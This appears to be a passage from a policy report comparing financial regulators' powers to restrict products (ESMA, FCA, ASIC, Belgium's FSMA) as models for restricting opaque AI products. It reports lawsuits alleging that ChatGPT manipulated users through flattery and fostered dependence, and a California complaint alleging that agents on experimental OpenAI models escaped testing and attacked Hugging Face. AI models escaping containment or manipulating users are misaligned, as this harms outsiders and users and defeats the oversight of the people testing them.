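David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made the sharpest objection about incumbents. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. VandeHei and Allen report that he described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, and said they could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin,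 2026) reports that in September Sacks had argued that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, the charge Sacks later made against the November plan. The plan partly answers this objection by applying, as Parekh notes, only to companies at or near the frontier. A business adapting a small model for its own use would presumably be exempt. Amodei also thinks that companies that comply should remain liable for harm, so he does not treat liability and regulation as alternatives.

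A start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay the fixed costs when it had the least revenue. Exempting small models also carries risks. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates have long warned that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. A law that covered these models would address the advocates' concern but impose on small developers the costs that Sacks objects to.

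## The case against a new power

Sacks was objecting to one plan for frontier models, but other critics oppose any new power to ban AI products, especially one to ban them for being hard to understand. Some argue that complexity is not harmful in itself, or that disclosure and existing duties are enough even for a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. Others would have the courts deal with harm, or leave bans to legislatures. Another argument, based on personal choice, could hold even if all of these failed.

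### Complexity and harm

The FSA's consultation on temporary rules drew 51 responses, and many of the industry's objections apply to AI with little change. Respondents objected to removing products merely for being complex, and said that rules based on perceived risk, without evidence of detriment, could become excessive. Some firms also warned against treating bad selling as a fault in the product.

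They had a point that complexity is a poor guide to whether a product suits its buyers. A binary option is a bad bet despite its very simple terms, and a pension fund can suit its members well even if it holds thousands of securities they could not name. Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives an AI example in *Regulators Must Avert Overreach When Targeting AI* (2023). In 2020, MIT scientists used a black-box model to find a potent new antibiotic, and they could test the molecule without knowing why the model had picked it. Solowey concludes that rules should focus on the outcomes of such systems and not restrict processes that nobody can yet fully explain.

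Opacity did little harm in that case because scientists could check the result before anyone relied on it. A new antibiotic must also pass clinical trials and win regulatory approval before doctors can prescribe it, whereas a chatbot's reply reaches the user immediately. Judging AI by its outputs therefore works best with the advance testing that opponents of new powers often want to avoid.

Solowey also warns against demanding perfection from AI when the law tolerates mistakes by human advisers. He adds that reaching more customers does not make any single conversation riskier. That is true, but human advisers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a flaw in a popular model can cause it to give the same bad advice to everyone who asks.

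The FSA accepted part of the industry's argument. It reserved bans for the most serious cases, and it generally did not count investment losses as detriment if the product was well designed and the firm had marketed it to suitable customers. A similar rule for AI would excuse an occasional wrong answer from a well-tested system used for a suitable purpose. But a developer that cannot predict how its model will behave might struggle to show that the model was well designed.

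The FSA refused to wait for harm to occur, and some of the industry's own suggestions help explain why. When the FSA asked what else might justify temporary rules, firms mentioned harm that would stay hidden for a long time and products so complex that staff needed extensive training to sell them. Demanding evidence is reasonable as long as evidence of likely harm counts. For a companion chatbot, that evidence could be a trial in which users with the memory feature withdrew from their friends more than users without it.

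### Disclosure and existing duties

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and investment advisers use AI and similar technology. The rule would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts, not just disclose them. The Cato Institute argued against the proposal in 2024. It said that the software's opacity matters little, because the conflict comes from the broker's stake in the sale, and the customer can see when the software recommends a particular product. Cato argued that people can understand that a broker earns more when they buy more, just as they can understand that nicotine is addictive without studying biochemistry. It thought that labels as simple as "Ad" or "Sponsored" could signal the conflict. The SEC withdrew its proposal in June 2025.

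Cato's argument works well for a conflict the seller knows about, but less well for a risk the developer has not discovered. Doctors can warn that nicotine is addictive because researchers have studied many smokers, but nobody can write a similar warning about a new chatbot feature until someone has studied its users. Suppose a broker trains a model to increase sales, and the model learns to show expensive products to customers who seem anxious. The broker could disclose that it profits from sales, but it could not disclose the tactic without first discovering it.

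The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee took a middle position in March 2024. According to Law360's *Evolving Regulatory Oversight For AI And Asset Management*, the committee wanted firms to remain free to eliminate, mitigate or disclose conflicts under the existing rules. It also acknowledged that disclosure might not be enough for some "inherently opaque and complex" technologies.

Some existing duties are more demanding than disclosure. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance applying this duty to decisions made with AI. The Federalist Society's *Opening the Black Box of Lending Compliance* quotes the bureau's warning that some black-box models make those reasons difficult or impossible to identify. A lender that cannot identify the reasons cannot legally use the model to refuse applicants.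 The duty restricts opacity only where people have a right to an explanation, and no official has to single out a product.

Such duties exist only where legislators or courts have created them. A rejected borrower can demand reasons, but someone whose companion chatbot advised them to leave their spouse has no comparable right. Mills had a similar worry that a general-purpose chatbot can do an adviser's work without an adviser's obligations.

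In a more recent article published by Cato, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) is less confident about present arrangements, at least for the most capable models. He considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and suggests that private specialists test frontier models under the supervision of federal agencies. The two articles are compatible, because the one from 2024 was about brokers' conflicts of interest. But both offer little support for relying on disclosure to address the larger risks.

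### Courts and liability

A court can deal with a harmful product without restricting a whole market. It hears evidence about what happened and can compensate the victims and order the company to change. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about its products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion to make users dependent on it. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would continue to improve them, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

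The states have not yet proved their case, but they were able to bring it largely under ordinary consumer protection law, which supports the view that regulators do not need a new power. But the remedies they want complicate that view. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT operates. Some of the demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that they were aligned with human values. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida, which had sued in June, went further in September by asking for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

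A judge who granted these requests would restrict a product, or require something close to advance approval, without a regulator's technical staff or its duty to consult the public. Florida's case and the eight new ones are also in nine different state courts, which could rule differently on the same chatbot.

An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors either. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Levy notes that the new safety measures did not apply to other companies, and that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the October suits by calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". This is the first-mover problem that ASIC gives as a reason for its intervention power.

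Opacity also makes private lawsuits harder to win. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, explains that victims need costly technical evidence to prove that the provider was at fault and that its system caused the harm. Many providers also limit their liability by contract. Other companies may learn little even from successful claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most such cases end in dismissal or settlement, so very few set a precedent.

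Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, so victims would not have to prove fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that this could hurt the people it is meant to protect if the added safety is worth less to them than the rise in their insurance costs. American liability law caused an insurance panic in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford cover or could not get it at all.

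*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) favors strict liability over regulation. Weil argues that a jury knows more than a regulator because it decides after a particular system has failed, while a regulator must estimate the risk beforehand. He also thinks that developers who expect to pay damages will look for safety measures that no rule yet requires. This is a serious objection to an intervention power, although the jury has its extra evidence only because someone has already been hurt.

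### Harms no company could pay for

A company worth $50 billion has as much to lose from a $50 billion disaster as from one costing $1 trillion. Liability gives it no further reason to prevent losses above $50 billion, and victims go unpaid for them. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares the scale of an AI catastrophe to Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Insurance would not fill the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in full or for the most part. Katrina cost about six times that amount, and the pandemic cost about 800 times that amount.

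Many smaller claims can also add up. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in October and discussed bankruptcy as a possible result.

Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected cost of that risk was

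0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The company would therefore pay each participant another $20 million in punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked, while it still had the money.

That award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness. The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If that chance was really 0.02%, the correct figure would be $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly. He accepts that his scheme fails if near misses are unlikely, because the first serious accident might then be the catastrophe itself.

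Weil would also have legislators require insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the cover nor set aside enough money of its own could not release the model. This comes very close to approval before release, with an insurer making the decision, and Weil acknowledges that it is a hybrid. Friedman would instead make other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one could not, in proportion to their own riskiness, so that they had a reason to watch each other. Both ideas would probably need legislation, and neither would raise enough to cover a $16 trillion loss, so for the largest risks liability needs to be combined with some form of control in advance.

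### Lists and official discretion

Which products adults may not have is partly a question of values, so there is a good democratic argument for leaving the decision to elected legislators. They can debate a ban in public and write it into a statute, as the EU has done with its list of prohibited AI practices, and companies can then plan around it.

Official discretion is less predictable. Respondents in 2013 complained that the FSA had not said how it would measure risk or how much evidence it would need. The FSA declined to set a threshold of detriment in advance because this might limit its successor's freedom to act. Most of the firms and trade bodies that answered its question on innovation expected the power to discourage it. Some thought firms would avoid being first to market with anything unusual and would offer only "vanilla" products.

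The FSA answered that the power was most likely to hamper innovation that did not benefit consumers, and three firms broadly agreed that it need not hold innovation back. The FSA also invited the industry to send evidence of good products that the power had suppressed. Such evidence is hard to collect because a firm that drops an idea early has no product to show.

Spain's experience suggests how sudden restrictions can do harm. In July 2023 its securities regulator extended limits on CFDs to exchange-traded futures and options, and firms had about 20 days to comply. Some stopped offering certain products because they could not guarantee compliance, according to the European exchanges' federation, FESE (2023). FESE has an interest here, since its members run the exchanges where these products trade. But a firm with only 20 days to rebuild its systems may well withdraw a product that the regulator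 meant to leave on sale.

Fixed lists have the opposite weakness, because legislators can prohibit only what they have thought of, and new AI features often appear faster than statutes. Friedman gives the example of a rule that covers only models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models once they became equally dangerous. A list can also be slow to shrink, since a prohibited feature that turns out to be harmless stays illegal until the legislature repeals the ban.

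Legislators could give regulators discretion but limit it. Frazier would leave technical testing to private bodies but reserve the power to block a model for a public agency. Congress would set deadlines for the agency's decisions, choose the court that hears appeals, and decide whether a model could stay in use with safeguards during an appeal. For exchange-traded products, FESE wants regulators to follow a set sequence of measures, such as better disclosure and changes to contracts, with a ban as the last resort. Under British law, the FCA must wait 12 months after a temporary rule's term ends before making substantially the same temporary rule again.

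An AI statute could go further and end an official's ban automatically unless the legislature voted to keep it. Elected representatives would then decide which bans last, although a company could still lose months of sales before they voted.

### Personal choice and risks to others

Some respondents in 2013 feared that the new power would end up "infantilising" investors who could judge for themselves how much risk to take. British law gives their view some weight, since the FCA must have regard to the general principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions.

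Opacity does not prevent someone from consenting to use an AI product, because adults accept many risks whose mechanisms they do not understand. A patient who agrees to an operation needs to know roughly how dangerous it is, but not how the anaesthetic works. People can even accept a risk of unknown size if they know that it is unknown, as volunteers in early drug trials do.

If OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, as the states allege, its users agreed to a smaller risk than the one they took. Children are a special case, and they are central to the October lawsuits. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. A regulator could respond to these problems by keeping a feature from minors and requiring a plain warning that its long-term effects are unknown. It would be harder to justify removing a companion chatbot's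 memory for well-informed adults, for their own good, without evidence that the feature made it hard for them to stop using the chatbot.

The argument from personal choice fails when the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and customers' freedom to use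 ChatGPT would not justify the attack.

A power to restrict products on sale would not have prevented that attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The attack is a reason for rules on how companies test and contain their systems. The same reasoning supports an intervention power when a released product puts outsiders at risk, for example by helping users break into computers or commit the kind of fraud that worries Mills.

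## Can opacity alone justify a restriction?

A financial regulator in the EU, the UK or Australia would struggle to restrict a product merely because nobody understands it. Opacity can help the regulator establish that there is a problem, and may be enough to do so under EU law. But the regulator must also consider how much harm the product is likely to do and whether the drawbacks of a restriction would outweigh its benefits. The nearest thing to a rule triggered by complexity itself is a Belgian scheme that banks joined voluntarily.

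### The conditions in EU law

The EU's intervention powers come from the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation. The EU's law database, EUR-Lex (2025), publishes the current text. Article 40 covers ESMA, which may restrict a product or practice only if all of these conditions hold:

- The measure deals with a significant concern about investor protection, or with a threat to financial stability or to the proper working of markets.
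- Existing EU rules on the product do not deal with the threat.
- National regulators have not acted, or have not done enough.
- The measure does not harm investors or the efficiency of markets out of proportion to its benefits.
- The measure does not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage.

ESMA must also notify national regulators before it acts.

Article 42 sets similar conditions for national regulators and adds some others. A national regulator needs reasonable grounds for its view, and must conclude that better supervision or enforcement of existing rules would not address the problem better. It must consult regulators in other member states that the measure may significantly affect. It must also send ESMA and all other national regulators the details and its evidence at least a month before the measure takes effect. In an emergency it can give 24 hours' notice, but the measure can then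 last no more than three months. ESMA publishes an opinion on whether each national measure is justified and proportionate. The national regulator may disregard that opinion if it immediately publishes its reasons.

A concern about investors is easier to establish than a threat to markets. In a recital to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/567* (2017), which supplements these articles, the European Commission explained that a "threat" requires greater concern than a "significant concern" does. An AI statute that copied this wording would make it easier to protect a product's users than to protect everyone else. That would be backwards for AI, because the case for intervening is stronger when the people at risk never chose the product.

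### Opacity in the list of factors

Articles 19 to 21 of the Delegated Regulation list the factors that regulators must consider when deciding whether a concern or threat exists. ESMA and the European Banking Authority (which covers certain deposits) each have 21 factors, and national regulators have 22. The UK kept a version of the national list after leaving the EU, with the FCA in place of the national regulators (*Supervisory measures on product intervention and position management*). Four of the factors deal mainly with opacity. The last column of the table gives a possible meaning for each in the case of a chatbot that remembers its users.

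| Factor | What a financial regulator considers | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Whether this type of client can follow the charges, the terms and the way the return is calculated | Whether users can follow how stored memories change the replies |
| Transparency | Hidden charges, the visibility of risks, misleading product names | Whether users can see what the chatbot has stored about them |
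| Degree of innovation | New structures or sales channels, and the market's past experience with similar products | Whether anyone has studied long-term use of a similar feature |
| Insufficient or unreliable information | Whether the maker or seller has told the intended buyers enough for an informed decision | Whether the developer has published tests of the risk |

Most of this concerns opacity to the buyer. The factor on past experience with similar products comes closer to covering risks that nobody knows, but no factor expressly addresses a product that its own maker cannot understand. A regulator could try to treat such a product as a case of insufficient information, since a developer cannot tell users about a risk it does not know. That reading seems reasonable, although the drafters were probably thinking of sellers who knew more than they disclosed.

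The list also includes factors that deal directly with harm. Regulators must consider the probability, scale and nature of any detriment, how many clients it might affect, how long it might last, and how fast sales are growing.

Regulators must assess the relevance of every factor, but they may find that a concern or threat exists "based on one or more of those factors and criteria". The Commission explained in another recital that having to assess every factor should not prevent intervention where only one "leads to such a concern or threat". Complexity alone could therefore, in principle, establish a significant investor protection concern.

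The words "leads to" require the regulator to show how complexity would hurt investors, perhaps because they would pay too much or take on losses they had not expected. The provision also covers only whether a concern or threat exists, so the conditions on existing rules, arbitrage and proportionality still apply.

### Innovation and crypto-assets

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1507* (2024), which Latham & Watkins' *MiCA* (2026) describes as in force, contains a similar list for crypto-assets. An early draft listed the degree of innovation as a factor. Only a business association and a non-governmental organisation responded to the public consultation on that draft. Both warned that the factor left too much room for error and could limit innovation, which might make Europe's digital sector less competitive. Member states and the European Banking Authority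 also commented, and the Commission amended the draft.

The final list of 19 factors for ESMA omits innovation but keeps complexity, transparency and insufficient information. The Commission again explained that a single factor could be enough.

A regulator of crypto-assets can therefore no longer cite novelty as a separate factor. This may make little practical difference, because there is usually little reliable information about a new product anyway. But the objections would apply at least as strongly to AI, where almost every product is new. A drafter who wanted an AI list to survive consultation would do better to rely on missing information than on novelty. The Commission could not on its own make the same change for ordinary financial instruments, because the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires it to include innovation in the list.

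### What proportionality requires

EU law lets ESMA and national regulators act "on a precautionary basis" before anyone has sold the product, so they need not wait for harm. The other conditions, including proportionality, must still hold.

ESMA has to weigh the damage its measure would do against the measure's benefits. The main benefit is preventing harm, so ESMA needs some idea of how much harm to expect. National regulators must take into account "the nature of the risks identified", the sophistication of the investors, and the effect on people who hold, use or benefit from the product. A regulator that knew only that a product was opaque would not yet have identified a risk.

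The amount of evidence it needs depends on what it wants to do, as an invented example shows. A measure passes a simple version of the test if

expected harm × share of harm prevented > cost of the measure

Evidence too thin to support a ban on a feature may still support a change to its default setting. Suppose a chatbot's memory is worth £2 million a month to its users. Banning the feature would prevent all the harm it causes but cost users the full £2 million, so the regulator would need to expect more than £2 million of harm a month. If the regulator instead had the developer switch memory off by default, users who wanted it could turn it back on. That might cost users £200,000 a month and prevent half the harm, so the regulator would need to expect more than £400,000 of harm a month. The law does not require regulators to do this arithmetic.

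Opacity does more to help a regulator meet the condition that existing rules be insufficient. If the developer of an opaque product has followed every disclosure rule and users still cannot judge the danger, the regulator has a good argument that those rules are not enough.

ESMA's first review of its binary options ban shows how much likely loss counts. In technical advice to the Commission, ESMA (2020) described two exclusions it had added. One covered binary options that lasted at least 90 days, came with a prospectus and left the provider fully hedged against price movements. The other covered products with two possible payouts, neither less than the client's investment. ESMA did not require a prospectus or a minimum term for these products. Such a product might have been as hard for a client to value as a banned one, but under its terms the client could not have lost the original stake.

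National regulators must publish the evidence that satisfies them on each condition. Article 40 requires ESMA to publish only what it is restricting and from when, though its 2018 decisions also set out its reasons and evidence in detail. The national rule seems the better model for AI, because it would let outsiders check whether a regulator had found a risk or only a gap in its own knowledge.

### The short-selling judgment

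EU law also limits how much discretion an agency such as ESMA may have. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (case C-270/12), the British government challenged another ESMA power, the power to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them later for less. Britain relied partly on *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment under which EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not a wide discretion to make policy. Britain argued that ESMA would be making policy whenever it decided whether a threat existed and how to respond.

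The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in January 2014. It found that the legislators had defined the power precisely enough for a court to review how ESMA used it. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to assess criteria set out in the legislation and consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. Its measures were temporary.

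The Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, adopted in May 2014, gives ESMA's product intervention power much the same structure. The Court has not decided whether a ban that protects retail clients would pass the same test, since the 2014 case concerned emergencies in markets. But an EU agency that could ban any AI product it found "too opaque" would be vulnerable to a legal challenge, because neither it nor a court would have a standard for how much opacity was too much. Legislators could reduce that risk with a list of factors, a duty to weigh costs and a time limit. The judgment applies less directly to national regulators, because *Meroni* concerns what EU institutions may delegate.

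### How long EU measures last

The time limits on ESMA's measures have changed since it acted in 2018. Under *Regulation (EU) No 600/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2014)*, as originally adopted, each measure expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it. ESMA renewed its measures on binary options and CFDs three times each, then let them lapse in July 2019.

ESMA told the Commission that this short cycle added to an already burdensome process. A proper review could require data from across the EU, and each renewal had to appear in every EU language. ESMA also thought a problem serious enough to justify intervention was unlikely to disappear within six months. It asked for a legal mechanism to make its measures permanent or, failing that, a limit of 18 months.

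Legislators had already agreed to a more modest change, which took effect in January 2022. ESMA must now review a measure at least every six months. After at least two consecutive renewals, it may renew the measure for a year at a time if it has analysed the effect on consumers. ESMA still gives the old three-month limit on its web page.

National regulators can impose permanent measures. They must revoke a measure once the conditions for it no longer hold, but they do not have to review it on any fixed date. A firm that wants a measure lifted may therefore have to press for a review itself.

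ESMA's experience is a reason to avoid very short time limits on AI restrictions. A regulator with three months might spend much of that time preparing the renewal instead of studying the product. Six months would leave more time for tests, and a requirement to publish new evidence at each renewal would discourage the regulator from renewing out of habit.

### The British threshold

British law sets a lower threshold. Under section 137D of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA may make the product intervention rules it considers necessary or expedient to protect consumers, promote competition or protect the integrity of markets. It must normally consult the public first, but section 138M lets it skip consultation if it considers that necessary or expedient for the same purposes. The FSA acknowledged in 2013 that this threshold was "set low" and that the situation need not be urgent.

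Neither section requires a finding of detriment. On the Act's wording alone, the FCA might be able to restrict a product because consumers could not understand it, provided the FCA reasonably thought the restriction necessary to protect them. The stricter tests come from the policy statement that section 138N of the Act requires the FCA to publish.

The FCA's current *Statement of policy* (2018) commits it to considering whether a rule would be an effective and proportionate way to address actual or potential detriment. The regulator also considers whether it has "sufficient and appropriate evidence", how many clients the problem could affect, how much each could lose, whether they are vulnerable, and whether the rule might itself cause harm.

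Complexity and opacity are not among these considerations. They could still influence the FCA's decision, since it also considers whether disclosure and competition are protecting consumers. In the earlier consultation, consumer groups had suggested that complex features and opaque charges could justify temporary rules. The FSA welcomed the suggestions but promised only to consider all the tools available to it.

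The FCA can make a temporary rule on less evidence than it would need for a permanent one, and without having to carry out a full cost-benefit analysis. The FSA expected courts to apply "proportionate evidential standards" and to bear in mind that Parliament had intended a prompt, temporary power. In return, firms are subject to a temporary rule for no more than 12 months.

Once a rule is in force, the burden of producing evidence shifts somewhat towards firms. The FCA may revoke the rule if new evidence shows that detriment is unlikely, and the firms that sell the product have the most to gain from finding it. An AI developer would be in the same position if it wanted to restore a suspended feature before the rule expired.

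The FCA must wait 12 months before repeating a temporary rule, counted from the end of the rule's original term even if the FCA revokes it early. If the FCA made a one-year rule on 1 January 2027, revoked it at the end of March because early tests were reassuring, and then received worse results in May, it could not make the same temporary rule until the end of 2028. In the meantime, it could consult on an ordinary rule or rely on a narrower exemption for cases in which delay would harm consumers.

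That arrangement gives a cautious regulator a reason to leave a rule in place for its full term. The problem would be worse in AI, because an update can change how a product behaves after it has passed a test. An AI statute could make it less risky to suspend a temporary rule early by letting the regulator reinstate it within the original 12 months, without extending that limit.

### Significant detriment in Australia

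Before making an intervention order in Australia, ASIC must be satisfied that a product has resulted, will result or is likely to result in significant detriment to retail clients. It must consider the nature and extent of the detriment, any actual or potential financial loss, and the effect on clients, and it must consult the people the order is likely to affect. ASIC's guide treats opacity as making significant detriment more likely, so in Australia opacity serves as evidence of harm but cannot replace it.

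The first order under this power led to litigation over which kinds of harm ASIC could count. In September 2019 ASIC acted against a form of short-term lending in which the lender kept its own charges low enough to avoid most consumer credit law. A separate company, Cigno, charged borrowers for arranging and managing the loans. ASIC found that the combined charges could reach almost ten times the amount borrowed.

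Cigno argued that the power did not reach harm caused by its separate service contracts. The Federal Court rejected its challenge in April 2020, and the court's appeal bench dismissed a further appeal in June 2021, holding that ASIC could consider what borrowers paid under the service contracts. The order had already lapsed in March 2021, after its full 18 months. ASIC made new orders on short-term credit in 2022.

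A similar approach would help an AI regulator, because one company often trains a model and another builds it into a product. The regulator could consider the harm done by a companion app even if the model caused no harm in other settings. But *Cigno* widened only the range of harm that ASIC could consider, and ASIC still had to show that harm was likely.

### Belgium's moratorium on complex products

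Belgium has come closest to restricting products for their complexity. In June 2011 its regulator, the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), called on banks and other distributors to stop selling certain structured products, which combine an investment with a derivative, to retail investors. The FSMA's *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* (2011) applies to funds, insurance contracts, notes and deposits, so a bank cannot avoid it by changing a product's legal form. Under the FSMA's guidance, distributors may exempt clients who hold at least €500,000 with one institution.

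The trade news service SRP summarised the four criteria. The asset on which the return depends must be accessible to investors, and the investment strategy must not be too complex. The formula for the return may use no more than three mechanisms. Investors must have clear information about costs, credit risk and market value. For example, the criteria rule out products based on credit default swaps, which are a form of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay.

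None of this requires the FSMA to find that a product is likely to hurt anyone. A distributor can count the mechanisms in the product's terms. In harder cases, it can ask the FSMA for approval, and the FSMA replies within five working days of receiving the necessary information.

The moratorium is voluntary, but distributors had good reason to join because the FSMA publishes signatories' names and supervises them in other matters. More than 70 institutions joined early on, including Belgium's four big banks, according to *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*. Febelfin, the Belgian banking federation, says almost all the country's financial institutions signed in 2011.

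ESMA concluded that a voluntary agreement between a regulator and an industry is not a product intervention measure under Article 42, because it does not bind anyone. The FSMA therefore did not have to notify other regulators of its voluntary moratorium or prove to them that it was proportionate. The FSMA's binding bans cover specified types of product, such as binary options and derivatives based on virtual currencies, according to its *Introductory Brochure*. Belgium is therefore a stronger precedent for asking an industry to avoid complexity than for forcing it to.

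The available figures suggest that the products became simpler. The FSMA barred 46 products in 2014 (SRP, *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*) and 20 in 2018. In 2019 it analysed 35 products with new features and barred 10 (SRP). It barred none in 2023, when it found the products less complex than before (SRP). The FSMA credits the moratorium with substantially reducing their complexity.

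The moratorium probably deserves some of that credit, since banks had little reason to design products that would fail the criteria. But changes in interest rates and investors' tastes could also have made simpler products more attractive. The figures count complex products, and do not show whether investors lost less money or paid lower charges. GlobalCapital's *SFOA* reported complaints from panellists at a derivatives conference that the moratorium had reduced competition and created an uneven playing field.

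The moratorium has also lasted far longer than its purpose suggested. It was to remain in force only until new rules were ready, and the FSMA's chairman, Jean-Paul Servais, said at the launch that it would allow a calm public consultation on them (FSMA). The FSMA's list of signatories, *Lijst van de distributeurs die vrijwillig zijn toegetreden tot het moratorium* (2026), was still current on 6 March 2026, almost 15 years after the launch.

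An AI regulator could copy the voluntary form more easily than the criteria. Counting three mechanisms in a formula has no equivalent for a language model, and a limit on parameters would be a poor test of whether users understood the risks. A workable list might require that users can inspect what a chatbot remembers, that it labels paid recommendations, and that the developer has tested it in long conversations. A developer could meet these criteria, which concern information and testing, with a model that nobody fully understands. A regulator that did not already supervise AI developers would also have less influence over them than the FSMA had over Belgian banks.

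### Thresholds and time limits compared

| Regime | Trigger | Evidence | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA | Significant investor protection concern, or a threat to markets or stability, that existing rules and national regulators have not dealt with | Assessment of 21 factors, any one of which may establish the concern; harm not out of proportion to benefits | Temporary but renewable | At least every six months; annual renewal possible after two consecutive renewals |
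| National regulators in the EU | Similar concern or threat in at least one member state | Reasonable grounds, with published evidence on each condition | Can be permanent; at most three months for urgent provisional measures | No fixed date, but the regulator must revoke the measure when the conditions no longer hold |
| FCA, temporary rules | Necessary or expedient to protect consumers, competition or market integrity | "Sufficient and appropriate", under the FCA's own policy | At most 12 months, then a 12-month bar on the same temporary rule | Optional during the term |
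| ASIC | Actual or likely significant detriment to retail clients | Nature and extent of detriment, financial loss and effect on clients | Up to 18 months, or longer with the minister's approval | Ministerial approval needed for an extension |
| Belgian moratorium (voluntary) | Failure to meet any of four criteria on complexity and transparency | The product's terms and information; no finding of harm | Until new rules replace it; in force since 2011 | No fixed date |

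## What regulators knew when they acted

EU law lets regulators restrict a product before anyone has sold it, but when ESMA restricted CFDs in 2018, brokers had been selling them for years and national regulators had already counted how many clients lost money on them. Most later restrictions in Europe and Australia also followed measured losses. The British cases are more varied, and the ban on crypto-derivatives may be the closest precedent for restricting a product because people cannot understand it.

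### The evidence on CFDs

ESMA agreed its measures on 27 March 2018. Its *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) set out the main evidence. Between 74% and 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, and average losses per client ranged from €1,600 to €29,000.

These figures came from separate studies by national regulators, which covered different periods and very different numbers of people. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, described the studies when it adopted its own restrictions on CFDs in July 2019, in its *General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2019).

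| Country | Sample | Period | Share losing money | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | About 290,000 accounts at 18 brokers | January to August 2017 | 76% | €1,600 |
| Ireland | Clients of the largest brokers | 2015 and 2016 | 74% | €2,700 |
| Norway | About 1,000 clients of six brokers | One or two years in 2014 and 2015 | 82% | €29,000 |
| Poland | 38,691 active accounts at ten firms | 2016 | 79% | 10,060 zlotys |
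| UK | Clients of eight brokers | One year, analysed in 2014 | 82% | £2,200 |

The €29,000 figure comes from the small Norwegian sample and the €1,600 figure from the very large Cypriot one, so a typical client's loss was probably much closer to the bottom of ESMA's range than the top.

The average result across all clients, winners included, is more informative than the share who lose, because a product could cause many small losses and a few large gains. In a British study of clients who paid for advice on CFDs or had someone manage their trading, 76% lost money. The losers lost £9,000 on average, and the average loss across all clients was around £4,100. The Croatian regulator studied 267 clients of one firm and found total losses of about €1,017,900 and total gains of about €420,000, a net loss of roughly €2,200 per client.

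The French regulator, the AMF, had the best evidence that the product itself caused clients' losses. It found that more than 89% of clients lost money between 2009 and 2013. That proportion hardly changed from year to year, although returns on shares and commodities varied a good deal. Clients who traded more, or for longer, lost more, so experience does not seem to have helped them. BaFin concluded that CFDs had a structural problem.

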